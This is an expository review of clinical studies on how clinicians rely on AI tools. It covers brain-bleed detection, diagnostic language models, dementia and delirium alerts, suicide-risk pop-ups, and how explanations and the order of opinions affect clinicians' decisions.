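*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) offers an almost direct comparison between deferring to AI and ordinary practice in detecting bleeding on brain CT. The study drew 3,409 scans at random from the 439,542 that three commercial AI programs had processed between April 2022 and December 2024. Each scan had a result from one of the programs, which the reporting radiologist could consult but did not have to. Two neuroradiology experts then determined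 that 1,101 of the scans showed a bleed.

The programs missed 45 bleeds and raised 293 false alarms. The radiologists missed 12 and raised 4. Every bleed that the programs missed appeared in the radiologist's report, and the programs had flagged all 12 that the radiologists missed. The published counts also show who was right when the two disagreed:

| | Scans | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
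| AI flagged a bleed, radiologist reported none | 305 | 293 | 12 |
| Radiologist reported a bleed, AI flagged none | 49 | 45 | 4 |

Radiologists were right in 338 of their 354 disagreements with the programs (95%). If they had always deferred, they would have made 338 errors in these cases instead of 16, missing more bleeds and raising more false alarms.

The 12 missed bleeds are still cases of under-reliance. One patient, a 45-year-old man who had broken his arm in an alcohol-related fall, had a small bleed between his skull and the lining of his brain. The program marked it, but the radiologist did not report it. Khoruzhaya and colleagues do not know why the radiologists did not use the correct results. The radiologists may have looked at the results and dismissed them, or never opened them.

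A radiologist who dismisses a flag after finding nothing on the scan is nearly always right, because only 12 of the 305 flags in that situation marked a real bleed. But the radiologist can also look at the scan again before deciding. At these rates, radiologists would have to recheck about 25 scans to find one more bleed, which may well be worthwhile for a condition this dangerous. Khoruzhaya and colleagues suggest saving the rechecks for the end of a shift, so that flags don't interrupt urgent work.

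The study found no bleeds that both the radiologist and the AI missed, which probably makes the combination look better than it is. The experts saw both the radiologist's report and the AI's result before deciding, which may have biased them towards one or the other. If the radiologist and the AI both missed a faint bleed, the experts could easily have missed it too, and the study would then have counted the scan as normal. With only 12 misses by radiologists to go on, the researchers calculate that the AI could also miss up to about a quarter of such cases.

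All the radiologists in the study worked with AI, so the study cannot show how much the programs contributed to the radiologists' high accuracy. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which an AI assistant improved radiologists' accuracy by 2.8%, and another study, under ordinary working conditions, that found no significant difference.

### Emergency neurology and the case for the model

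In *Development and prospective shadow evaluation of a domain-specific large language model*, a study from Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing, Guo, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested Xuanwu-NeuroAid, a language model adapted to emergency neurology, on 433 patients. The model ran alongside normal care without influencing it. It diagnosed 79.4% of patients correctly, compared with 65.4% for emergency physicians. With the model's help, physicians reached 75.1%, still below the model alone.

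Assistance therefore gave the physicians about two-thirds of the improvement that deference would have given them. The gap that remained sets a minimum for under-reliance, because

assisted accuracy − model's accuracy = share of patients only the physician got right − share only the model got right

Assisted physicians were right in 75.1% of patients and the model in 79.4%, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. So in at least 4.3% of patients, the model was right and the assisted physician was wrong. That is about 19 people, if the assisted figure covers all 433. The true number is higher if physicians also corrected some of the model's errors, as they probably did. On average, these physicians would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the model's diagnosis.

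That supports the second premise for one group of physicians at one hospital, but a hospital would need more evidence before adopting a policy of deferring to the model. The model was most accurate on diseases of the brain's blood vessels, such as stroke, where it got 85.2% correct, so it must have been less accurate on the other conditions taken together. The overall figures also weight all wrong diagnoses equally, so a missed stroke counts the same as a mislabelled harmless dizzy spell.

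The patients were probably easier to assess than emergency patients in general. *Application of large language models in emergency neurology*, a registry entry that appears to describe the same study, excludes people who went straight to resuscitation, had unstable vital signs or could not communicate effectively. These criteria would rule out many patients with severe strokes or prolonged seizures.

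*Domain-Specific Large Language Model Assistance for Emergency Neurological Diagnosis and Treatment* (2026) is a larger trial testing whether version 2.0 of the model helps physicians in actual care. It has a planned enrolment of 1,360 patients at three Chinese hospitals and randomly assigns physicians to work with or without the model. Those with the model can question it repeatedly and override it. The investigators will compare the quality of diagnosis at 30 days. The trial began in June 2026, and its registry entry lists it as recruiting, with no results.

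In October 2026, Microsoft AI reported an even larger advantage for a model in medicine generally. Its system, MAI-DxO, starts from a patient's initial complaint, then asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it solved 83.2% of 304 difficult published cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference works. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

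The cases were simulated, and Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that the software running the simulation could make up an answer when a patient's record did not contain one. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency cases corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. The results strongly support the first premise for generalists working on written cases. They don't test the second, because they compare physicians with the system and do not cover physicians who saw its diagnosis and could reject it.

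### Which error does more harm

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that measured under-reliance and over-reliance in the same people. The 125 participants were radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries. Each looked for bleeding in the same 50 brain CT cases in three separate sessions: once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and marks on the scan. Under-reliance on correct advice reduced their performance more than over-reliance on wrong advice did, and was also associated with high uncertainty. The participants' average age was 28.5, so the result may not apply to experienced neuroradiologists.

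Whether under-reliance or over-reliance causes more errors depends partly on the tool's accuracy. A tool that is right in 90% of cases gives clinicians nine chances to reject a correct prediction for every chance to accept a wrong one. Under-reliance could then cause more errors even for a clinician who rarely rejects correct predictions and often accepts wrong ones. If the tool were less accurate, over-reliance could become the larger problem for the same clinician.

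Under-reliance was also the more common error across six studies outside neurology, which Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) combined in *Calibrating Reliance*. More than 300 medical professionals judged knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings or endoscopy images. Participants recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. When the AI's diagnosis differed from theirs, they changed their own only 28% of the time. They rarely gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one from the AI, but when their own was wrong and the AI's was correct, they kept their own nearly twice as often as they switched.

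Cabitza and colleagues also report that only 28% of decisions showed "appropriate reliance", but their definition is strict. When the clinician and the AI agreed on the correct diagnosis, the decision counted only if the clinician became more confident. Many of the remaining 72% may therefore have been good decisions by clinicians who were already confident. The results also varied, and in the study of spinal X-rays, participants who started with the wrong answer accepted correct advice more often than they rejected it.

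### False alarms and lost trust

Frequent false alarms give clinicians a reason to disregard a tool. At 10% prevalence, roughly that at Singapore General Hospital, the Moscow programs' average sensitivity and specificity would produce about 96 correct flags and 114 false ones per 1,000 scans. More than half of the flags would be wrong, even though the programs would classify nearly nine in ten scans correctly.

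Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely and found this kind of frustration. Only 12 thought false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 22 said the extra time reviewing them outweighed the tool's benefits. Neuroradiologists were more likely to say so (12 of 23) than other radiologists (10 of 42). In their comments, respondents blamed many false alarms on calcium deposits and on image artefacts, such as those caused by patient movement.

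About half the respondents trusted the program when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it disagreed. A tool that clinicians believe only when it confirms their own reading can make them more confident but will seldom correct their errors. The respondents' distrust may still match their experience of the program, as distrust among the Moscow radiologists would have. The survey recorded opinions without checking any scans, so its results don't show how many correct flags the respondents rejected. A third of the respondents said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions, so a tool they distrust may still influence them.

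### Explanations

An explanation might help clinicians reject wrong outputs and accept correct ones by showing them the evidence behind each. On a brain scan, the explanation can be an outline around the suspected bleed. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, such outlines reduced under-reliance and improved performance and confidence, particularly in difficult cases with a bleed, but they did not save time. An outline shows a doubtful reader where to look again, which probably explains why it helped most when the bleed was hard to see.

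Neurologists have also tested AI explanations for electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that classifies seizures and similar patterns in intensive care patients. The model explains each classification by showing similar earlier EEG samples, so that readers can judge the similarity for themselves. In the version of the study published in 2024, eight readers classified 100 samples, and their accuracy rose from 47% to 71% with the model's help. They saw either both the prediction and the explanation or neither, so it is unclear how much of the gain, if any, came from the explanation.

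In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of a model's estimate and of its explanation separately, using fetal ultrasound. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from 65 images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation based on parts of similar images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added, but the second drop was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days.

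The clinicians' responses to the explanations varied widely. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing the explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate. Neither experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit. Participants' confidence rose slightly with the explanations, but their trust in the model did not, and under-reliance remained more than twice as common as over-reliance. These clinicians do not normally judge fetal age by eye, so they had more reason to defer to the model than a neurologist reading a familiar kind of scan would.

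Chatbots' written explanations may persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which such explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale. Digital Health Insights reports that explanations written by language models did not make physicians significantly more accurate than the prediction alone did, but brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

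### Withholding doubtful predictions

A tool can also withhold predictions that are likely to mislead. The chest radiologists did worst with mid-range probabilities, so a hospital might show only predictions near 0 or 100%. Developers who simulate such a tool usually assume that clinicians will perform as well when it withholds a prediction as they would without AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 US clinicians who treat patients in hospital for acute respiratory failure. The condition is not neurological but, like dementia, it can have several causes at once. Participants decided whether to treat each of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease). They judged three cases without AI and then six with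 it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions, and a few correct ones, with a message that the model "defers to you".

The table covers only those diagnoses for which the system would withhold its prediction.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated a condition the patient did not have | Failed to treat a condition the patient had |
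|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Misleading predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Misleading predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the misleading predictions reduced unnecessary treatment to about the level without AI, but clinicians missed conditions as often as when they saw those predictions. They seem to have interpreted a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the remaining predictions drew clinicians' attention to the conditions they covered. If a dementia tool gave a probability for Alzheimer's disease but withheld one for Lewy body dementia, a neurologist might likewise consider Lewy body dementia too little.

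Missed conditions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. This suggests that people can learn what it means when a tool does not flag a condition. However, the experienced users were also more often physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

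The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A real tool could use only its own uncertainty, so it would still show the wrong predictions made with the most confidence.

### Confidence signals

Software can attach a warning to a doubtful answer instead of hiding it. The trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, tested this on 72 physicians with AI training. They worked through six written general medicine cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

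Together, the general accuracy figure and the traffic light raised the physicians' reasoning scores by 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Physicians can use the accuracy figure to judge how much to trust the tool overall, and the traffic light to decide which answers to check. Only the traffic light could reduce both kinds of error, but the trial tested the two together, so its results cannot show which one raised the scores.

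The design also favoured suspicion because half the recommendations contained errors. A physician who became warier of all of them would avoid many mistakes and lose relatively little good advice. When errors are rare, the same wariness could increase under-reliance. The overall score does not show whether physicians with the traffic light rejected more correct recommendations.

A warning also depends on the accuracy of the rating behind it, and a language model may not rate its own answers accurately. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared ChatGPT with two intensive care specialists in predicting a dangerous loss of blood flow to the brain after an aneurysm has burst. In the main analysis, the model distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients about as well as the specialists, but its confidence score did not reliably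 indicate whether it was right. Using ratings from several other models may reduce this problem, unless those models make the same mistakes.

### Who gives an opinion first

Clinicians who commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's cannot anchor on the AI's answer, but they may be reluctant to change their own. All participants in the six studies by Cabitza and colleagues committed to a diagnosis first, which may be one reason they so often rejected correct advice.

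In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to see a customised GPT-4 system's diagnoses either before or after giving their own on up to six written cases. The system then compared the two sets of diagnoses, pointed out disagreements and criticised each suggestion. Physicians who saw the AI's diagnoses first scored 85% on average. Those who saw them second averaged 75% beforehand and 82% afterwards.

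The 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. The AI alone scored 87% in the main analysis, better than the physicians, so being drawn towards its view would usually have helped them. The researchers did not insert wrong AI answers to test which order protected physicians better. In the group that committed to an answer first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after the AI's input and fell in 12. Some of these changes may have come simply from taking a second look.

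The order also affected the AI's answers. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of those cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The system had instructions to ignore the physician's answers, but they sometimes influenced it anyway. A neurologist who types "probably Alzheimer's disease" and then asks for a second opinion may get their own diagnosis back and count the agreement as new evidence. Software could prevent this by having the AI complete its assessment before it receives the clinician's.

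## Which patients and diseases clinicians notice

In the experiments on reliance, researchers had already chosen the patient and usually the disease in question. In ordinary practice, a doctor must first notice that something may be wrong. Before the bookkeeper could reach a memory clinic, her family doctor had to wonder about her memory, perhaps during a visit about her blood pressure. Doctors often fail to notice. *Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High‐Risk Patients in Primary Care* (Barnes, Karliner and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about half of people with dementia and 90% of those with MCI have no diagnosis.

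A tool that draws attention to the right patients could change who gets a diagnosis without changing how doctors weigh evidence. But even an accurate tool won't help if doctors overlook its output or don't have time to act on it.

### A dementia alert in nine clinics

Boustani and colleagues tested the health-record model for dementia in nine primary care clinics in low-income neighbourhoods of Indianapolis. The clinics had 5,325 eligible patients aged 65 or over, none with recorded dementia or MCI. The researchers randomly assigned three clinics to each of three groups. The first group provided usual care, which included no routine screening. In the second, doctors received the model's positive results. In the third, doctors received those results and patients were invited to fill in the Quick Dementia Rating System, a set of ten multiple-choice questions that takes less than three minutes.

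When either tool gave a positive result, the doctor received an inbox message in the record system listing the main reasons for the result and recommending referral to a specialist brain clinic. The model scored patients in all nine clinics, but doctors in the usual-care group never saw its results.

| | Usual care | AI alert | AI alert and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,724 | 1,300 | 2,301 |
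| New diagnosis of dementia or MCI within a year | 213 (12.4%) | 134 (10.3%) | 355 (15.4%) |
| Tests or treatment of the kind used for dementia | 500 (29.0%) | 362 (27.8%) | 844 (36.7%) |

After adjustment for age, sex, race and ethnicity, the odds of a new diagnosis were 31% higher with the alert and questionnaire than with usual care (95% confidence interval 5% to 64% higher). The odds were 16% lower with the alert alone than with usual care, but the confidence interval runs from 37% lower to 11% higher, so the alert alone may have made no difference.

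### Why the alert alone did not help

Doctors who received only the AI alert ordered no more tests than doctors in usual care. The alert therefore seems to have failed before it could affect diagnosis, because doctors either did not notice the messages or did not act on them. The number of tests is a crude measure, though, because it includes thyroid and vitamin tests that doctors also order for other reasons.

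The number of alerts may be part of the explanation. In the third group, the model flagged 663 of the 1,825 patients who had no questionnaire result, or 36%. If it flagged a similar share in the alert-only clinics, doctors there received alerts about more than a third of their older patients. Most flagged patients do not later receive a diagnosis. The system logs also showed problems with uptake when the alerts first went live, and the researchers had to retrain staff and change the display.

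Doctors may also have learned little from the alerts. Patients with a positive result were more likely to receive a diagnosis in every group of clinics, including those where doctors never saw the result. The model uses what the patient's own doctors entered in the record, so a family doctor who has already written "forgetful, daughter worried" in the bookkeeper's record gains little from an alert based on that note.

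### What the questionnaire may have added

The better result in the third group is harder to explain, because only 476 of its 2,301 patients (20.7%) completed the questionnaire. Patients had to fill it in through an online portal, and only 40% of older patients in the wider health system had an active account.

Very few of the extra diagnoses can have come directly from patients' answers. At the usual-care rate, the third group would have had about 284 diagnoses, so it had about 71 extra. Patients with no questionnaire result received 290 diagnoses, where the usual-care rate predicts 225. Patients who completed it received 65, where the same rate predicts 59. About nine in ten of the extra diagnoses therefore went to people whose doctors had no answers to read. (People who manage an online portal may be healthier than average, in which case 59 is too high a prediction and the answers had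 a larger effect.)

Boustani and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire made doctors trust the AI alert more. If so, the extra diagnoses should be concentrated among patients the model flagged. But the model had not flagged 131 of the 290 patients diagnosed without a questionnaire result, so neither tool sent the doctor a message about those 131. Many of them would have been diagnosed anyway. The invitation may also have led some patients or relatives to mention memory problems at the visit, or made the staff more alert to dementia in all patients.

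The trial by Boustani and colleagues cannot separate these explanations because no group used the questionnaire alone. A physician who rated the trial for an evidence service at McMaster University doubted that the algorithm added anything, since a patient's report of dementia symptoms might prompt the diagnosis without it.

### Few clinics and unchecked diagnoses

With three clinics in each group, chance could easily have put clinics that diagnose dementia more readily into the same group. The alert-only group's clinics had 27, 461 and 812 patients, so its result depends mostly on the largest one. The largest clinic in the third group had 1,131 patients. If its doctors already diagnosed dementia in six more patients per 100 than doctors elsewhere, that alone would account for the whole difference from usual care.

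The analysis allowed for differences between clinics, which explained less than 1% of the variation in diagnosis, and a comparison of clinic averages gave a result in the same direction. But with only nine clinics, the estimate of how much they differ is rough. The staff also knew which group they were in, according to the trial's protocol, *Digital detection of dementia (D3)* (Kleiman, Plewes and colleagues, 2022).

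Kleiman and colleagues predicted in their protocol that the combination would raise new diagnoses from 6% to 13%. The usual-care clinics reached 12.4% without any tool, so the difference was about 3 percentage points instead of the predicted 7. The researchers also planned an identical trial in Miami, which could show whether the benefit occurs elsewhere.

More diagnoses are an improvement only if they are correct. The researchers counted diagnostic codes in patients' records and did not have specialists re-examine anyone, so a doctor who entered a code for MCI after an alert and one story about lost keys would add as much to the total as one who found real dementia. The extra 71 diagnoses could be mostly correct and overdue, mostly wrong, or a mixture. The group later compared the output of new versions of the model with specialists' consensus diagnoses in 204 patients from Indianapolis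 health centres (*Passive digital markers (PDMs) for Early Detection of ADRD*, Boustani, Prince and colleagues, 2025).

Barnes and colleagues used an approach that did not rely on a busy doctor reading a message about each flagged patient. Their algorithm, eRADAR, flagged roughly the 15% of patients with the highest risk scores in two US health systems. A researcher based in the clinic then offered some doctors' flagged patients a "brain health" visit with a cognitive test and passed the findings to the doctor. In preliminary results, 29% of the invited patients at one system and 31% at the other came. About half of those who came had possible dementia or MCI, which is about 15 people for every 100 invitations.

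Older, Black and Asian patients were much less likely to attend the visit, as were Spanish speakers in the system that offered visits in Spanish. The algorithm's designers had lowered the cutoff for Black patients at that system so that the algorithm would detect dementia as well in them as in other patients. These patients still did not receive equal attention, because fewer of them attended the visit.

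### Searching the notes for overlooked concerns

Health-record models mostly use coded data and keywords, but the first sign of dementia may appear in a nurse's note. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, built a system that searches such notes for cognitive concerns and described it in *npj Digital Medicine* in January 2026. It consists of five programs that run on a small open-weight language model. One classifies the notes, two analyze why cases were missed or false alarms raised, and the other two use those findings to improve the first program's instructions. The system could find a concern raised by a spouse, but only if somebody had written it down.

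The researchers used more than 3,300 notes from 200 patients. In the set they used to refine the system, half the patients had a cognitive concern and sensitivity reached 91%. In a second, more realistic set, clinicians had marked a third of the patients as having a concern. The system missed nearly four in ten of them (sensitivity 62%), but false flags would be rare because specificity was 98%.

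CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), the research group's own account, attributes the fall in sensitivity to the lower share of patients with a concern. That cannot be the whole reason, because sensitivity does not in itself depend on how common the concern is. The system had repeatedly corrected its own instructions using the first set of cases, which probably inflated its measured performance on that set. The cases in the second set may also have been harder to recognise. Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline* reports that the system struggled when a concern appeared only in a list of problems, with no description.

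The most widely reported result is that expert reviewers sided with the AI in 44% of disagreements. In Fierce Healthcare's *Study*, that figure covers 16 patients whom the AI had apparently missed, so the reviewers agreed with it on about seven. (The hospital's own statement gives 58%, apparently for a wider set of disagreements.) If 16 misses correspond to a sensitivity of 62%, the original labels recorded a concern for about 42 patients. Excluding the seven patients on whom the reviewers sided with the AI raises sensitivity to about 74%. This estimate is generous because the experts re-read only cases of disagreement, so they would not have found concerns that both the AI and the first reviewers had missed.

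In these seven cases, the AI found no concern and the experts agreed with it. The cases show that the AI was reasonably cautious, but not that it identified any patient whom clinicians had missed. CLAI nevertheless presents the result as evidence that the AI sometimes detected patterns that people had overlooked. The first reviewers had also seen the patients' full records, whereas the AI had only the notes. The AI could therefore be right that the notes contained no evidence of a problem even if the patient had one.

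The system is not yet in clinical use. In Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?*, Julia Adler-Milstein, a health informatics researcher outside the project, says that flags help if they are accurate, go to the right person on the care team and lead to a clear next step. The Indianapolis alert recommended a clear next step, but relied on a family doctor with a full inbox to make the referral.

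### A delirium model with its own team

Delirium is sudden confusion brought on by illness, surgery or drugs, and hospital staff often miss it. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York has a team that looks for it with the Confusion Assessment Method, a structured bedside assessment. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model that flags patients to this team changed the team's choice of whom to assess.

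Before the model was introduced, the team assessed each eligible patient once. Since February 2023, the model has used test results, vital signs and clinical notes to give a daily risk score to patients aged 60 or over who are not in intensive care. The patient list shows whether each patient's risk is high or low, and the assessors see the high-risk patients first. The median monthly detection rate rose from 4.4% of assessed patients to 17.2%.

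Much of that rise would be expected because the team was assessing patients who were more likely to have delirium, so it does not mean that the team became four times better at recognising the condition. But the team also found more cases in total. It found delirium in 184 of 3,992 assessed admissions (about one in 22) in the 13 months before any model was used, and in 519 of 3,031 (about one in six) in 13 months with the latest version.

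The study had no control group, and the two periods were four to five years apart. Assessed patients in the second period were sicker and stayed in hospital for a median of 13 days, compared with seven in the first. The model probably selected some of these sicker patients, but the hospital's patient population may also have changed. The new system also allows repeat assessments, which gives the team more chances to detect delirium in patients who stay for weeks.

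The strongest predictor in the model was whether the patient knew who and where they were and what day it was. Staff had therefore often recorded a sign of confusion before the model flagged the patient. The model brought that record to someone trained to assess it. It is less clear whether patients benefited. The typical daily dose of benzodiazepines, sedatives that can cause delirium, was lower in the second period, but the share of patients who received them rose from 21% to 45%.

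### Pop-ups, icons and alert fatigue

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Vanderbilt University's neurology clinics that isolated the effect of how an alert appears. The trial used a model that estimates a patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. The model does not predict neurological disease, but some neurological patients, such as those with Huntington's disease, have a raised risk of suicide, and the clinics did not routinely ask patients about suicide.

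The model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits (8%). The record system randomly assigned each flagged visit to one of two displays. In one, a window interrupted the clinician with a message, and an icon appeared in the patient's summary panel. In the other, only the icon appeared, and the clinician had to move the cursor over it to see the same message.

Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%) and 12 of 307 with the icon alone (4%). The information and the patients' average risk were almost the same in both groups, so the difference came from how the alert was displayed. Clinicians documented an assessment in 22% of visits with the pop-up and 4% with the icon, compared with 8% of visits by patients with a similar risk in the year before. These figures give no sign that the icon was better than no alert, although the comparison with the previous year was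 not randomised.

The trial did not show that the extra attention helped patients. In the following 30 days, the investigators found no suicide attempts or recorded suicidal thoughts in either group. The model's average risk estimate was about 3.3%, which would mean about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics or the hospital's records missed some attempts.

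Interrupting alerts can cause alert fatigue, the tendency of clinicians who see many alerts to dismiss them without reading them properly. The trial could not reveal this effect because it ran for six months in a few clinics, and its 71 clinicians saw an average of only about four pop-ups each. A neurologist whose software also interrupts for dementia, delirium, drug interactions and stroke might dismiss the suicide alert far more often than the trial suggests.

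Clinicians tend to dislike interruptive alerts, although these work best. Walsh and colleagues cite research in which clinicians preferred passive alerts but admitted they might not see them. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026), ten of the 11 emergency and intensive care clinicians who were shown mock alerts preferred an opt-in design. Hospitals can reduce this conflict by interrupting clinicians rarely. The Vanderbilt model triggered an interruption in about one visit in 26, because half of its flags produced only an icon. If the Indianapolis model had used pop-ups instead of inbox messages, more than a third of older patients might have triggered one, and doctors could soon have started closing them out of habit.

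### Patients and diseases without a flag

Clinicians who spend time on flagged patients may have less time for others. The Mount Sinai team openly accepted this because it could not assess every patient repeatedly. Over 13 months, the latest model scored 19,615 admissions and the team assessed 3,031. The team did not check most of the rest for delirium.

This also makes it hard to know how many cases the model missed. Friedman and colleagues report a sensitivity of 83%, a specificity of 90% and a positive predictive value of 19%. These figures are consistent only if slightly under 3% of patients had delirium, which is close to the 519 cases the team found among all 19,615 admissions. The team therefore seems to have counted unassessed patients as free of delirium. If any of them had it, the true sensitivity would be lower.

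Doctors in Indianapolis also diagnosed patients the model had not flagged. These patients received 45% of the 290 diagnoses made in people without a questionnaire result. A clinic that investigated only flagged patients would have missed them, assuming the diagnoses were correct. The lower rate of diagnosis in the alert-only clinics could mean that doctors there were reassured when they received no message, as the breast screening readers may have been when cancers were unmarked. It could just as well be chance, and the trial did not record how doctors thought about unflagged patients.

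A flag also directs attention to one disease. A dementia alert may lead the bookkeeper's doctor to ask about her memory and overlook a new sleeping tablet or depression, either of which could explain her forgetfulness. The Indianapolis alert offered some protection because it recommended a full assessment, including blood tests for treatable causes such as vitamin deficiency. However, the trial counted only diagnoses of dementia and MCI, so it would not have recorded whether an alert led a doctor to discover or miss depression.

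### Whether clinicians know that a tool has influenced them

A doctor who refers the bookkeeper after an alert may believe that her answers prompted the referral. To test whether clinicians recognise a tool's influence, researchers have to compare what clinicians report with the tool's measured effect on their decisions. The closest comparison comes from intensive care and concerns treatment. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor judged some cases without advice, some with other doctors' doses, some with an AI's suggestion and some with the suggestion and an explanation.

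The AI's suggestion shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with no advice, and by 85 when an explanation accompanied it. Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. Neither these ratings nor the doctors' enthusiasm for AI before the experiment was related to how closely their doses followed the explained suggestions.

Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to judge explanations. Their result is weaker evidence that doctors lack insight into how much they rely on the AI, because a doctor can, without contradiction, find an explanation useless and still accept the dose. The study also measured how close each prescription was to the AI's suggestion, and some doctors would have chosen that dose anyway.

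Recording clinicians' decisions before and after they see the AI's advice measures its influence more directly. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors in a simulated intensive care unit changed their prescription after seeing the AI's suggestion in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Asking them after each case how much the AI had influenced them would have allowed a comparison between the influence they perceived and the changes they made.

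Interviews suggest that clinicians recognise the danger of over-relying on AI more readily in general than in their own work. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee family doctors in Germany, one trainee said they would never simply adopt an AI's answer, and some thought less experienced doctors were more susceptible. Only three described a case in which they had risked being strongly influenced. Similarly, 79% of the 57 clinicians surveyed by Darla and colleagues agreed that over-reliance on AI endangers patients, but few of the radiologists in the brain-bleed survey said they looked less carefully at unmarked scans. The two groups answered different questions, and the radiologists may have been right about themselves.

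Some clinicians notice the influence as it happens. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, a physician who had used an AI risk prediction from the start of a case said that "it immediately gives me a direction in which I think". Many others in that study preferred to complete their own assessment first and then use the prediction to question it, which gave them an earlier opinion to compare with their final one. A family doctor who first thinks of dementia when an alert appears has no earlier opinion to compare, and cannot know whether they would have considered it anyway.

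## How a prediction changes the reading of symptoms

Joan and Maria, both 66, see the same neurologist. Each says she keeps forgetting people's names but scores normally on memory tests, so both have subjective cognitive decline (SCD). An AI tool has already analysed their scans and blood results and estimated a 30% chance that Joan has early Alzheimer's disease and a 3% chance that Maria does.

### What the score may change

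Suppose the tool is well calibrated and one in five women like these has depression, whether or not she has Alzheimer's disease. Suppose also that 80% of women with either or both conditions complain of forgetting names, compared with 30% of women with neither. With these invented figures, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities.

| | Joan | Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, before the complaint | 30% | 3% |
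| Alzheimer's disease, after the complaint | 46% | 6% |
| Depression, before the complaint | 20% | 20% |
| Depression, after the complaint | 31% | 39% |

The complaint doubles the odds of Alzheimer's disease in both women, so their final probabilities differ only because their starting probabilities did. That difference can justify offering Joan a biomarker test or seeing her again sooner.

Joan's high score does not justify skipping questions about her mood. The complaint makes depression more likely in both women, and Joan's score lowers the probability of depression only from 39% to 31%. The same reasoning applies to poor sleep, a sedating drug or another brain disease. Joan could also have both Alzheimer's disease and depression, and treating the depression might still help her memory.

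The score should not affect the observations the neurologist records either. A neurologist who has seen the scores might write "progressive memory loss" for Joan and "occasional lapses, normal for age" for Maria, although the women said the same thing. A colleague who later reads Joan's notes alongside her score would count the score twice, because it has already shaped the wording.

Expectations help clinicians interpret ambiguous signs. A patient who pauses before a word may be struggling to find it or simply thinking. If Joan has a higher calibrated risk score than Maria, Joan's pause is more likely to be a word-finding problem, which is a good reason to consider the score when interpreting it. But if the score turns out to be wrong, another doctor can reinterpret the pauses only if the notes record what happened, such as "paused before four of ten picture names", rather than just "word-finding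 difficulty".

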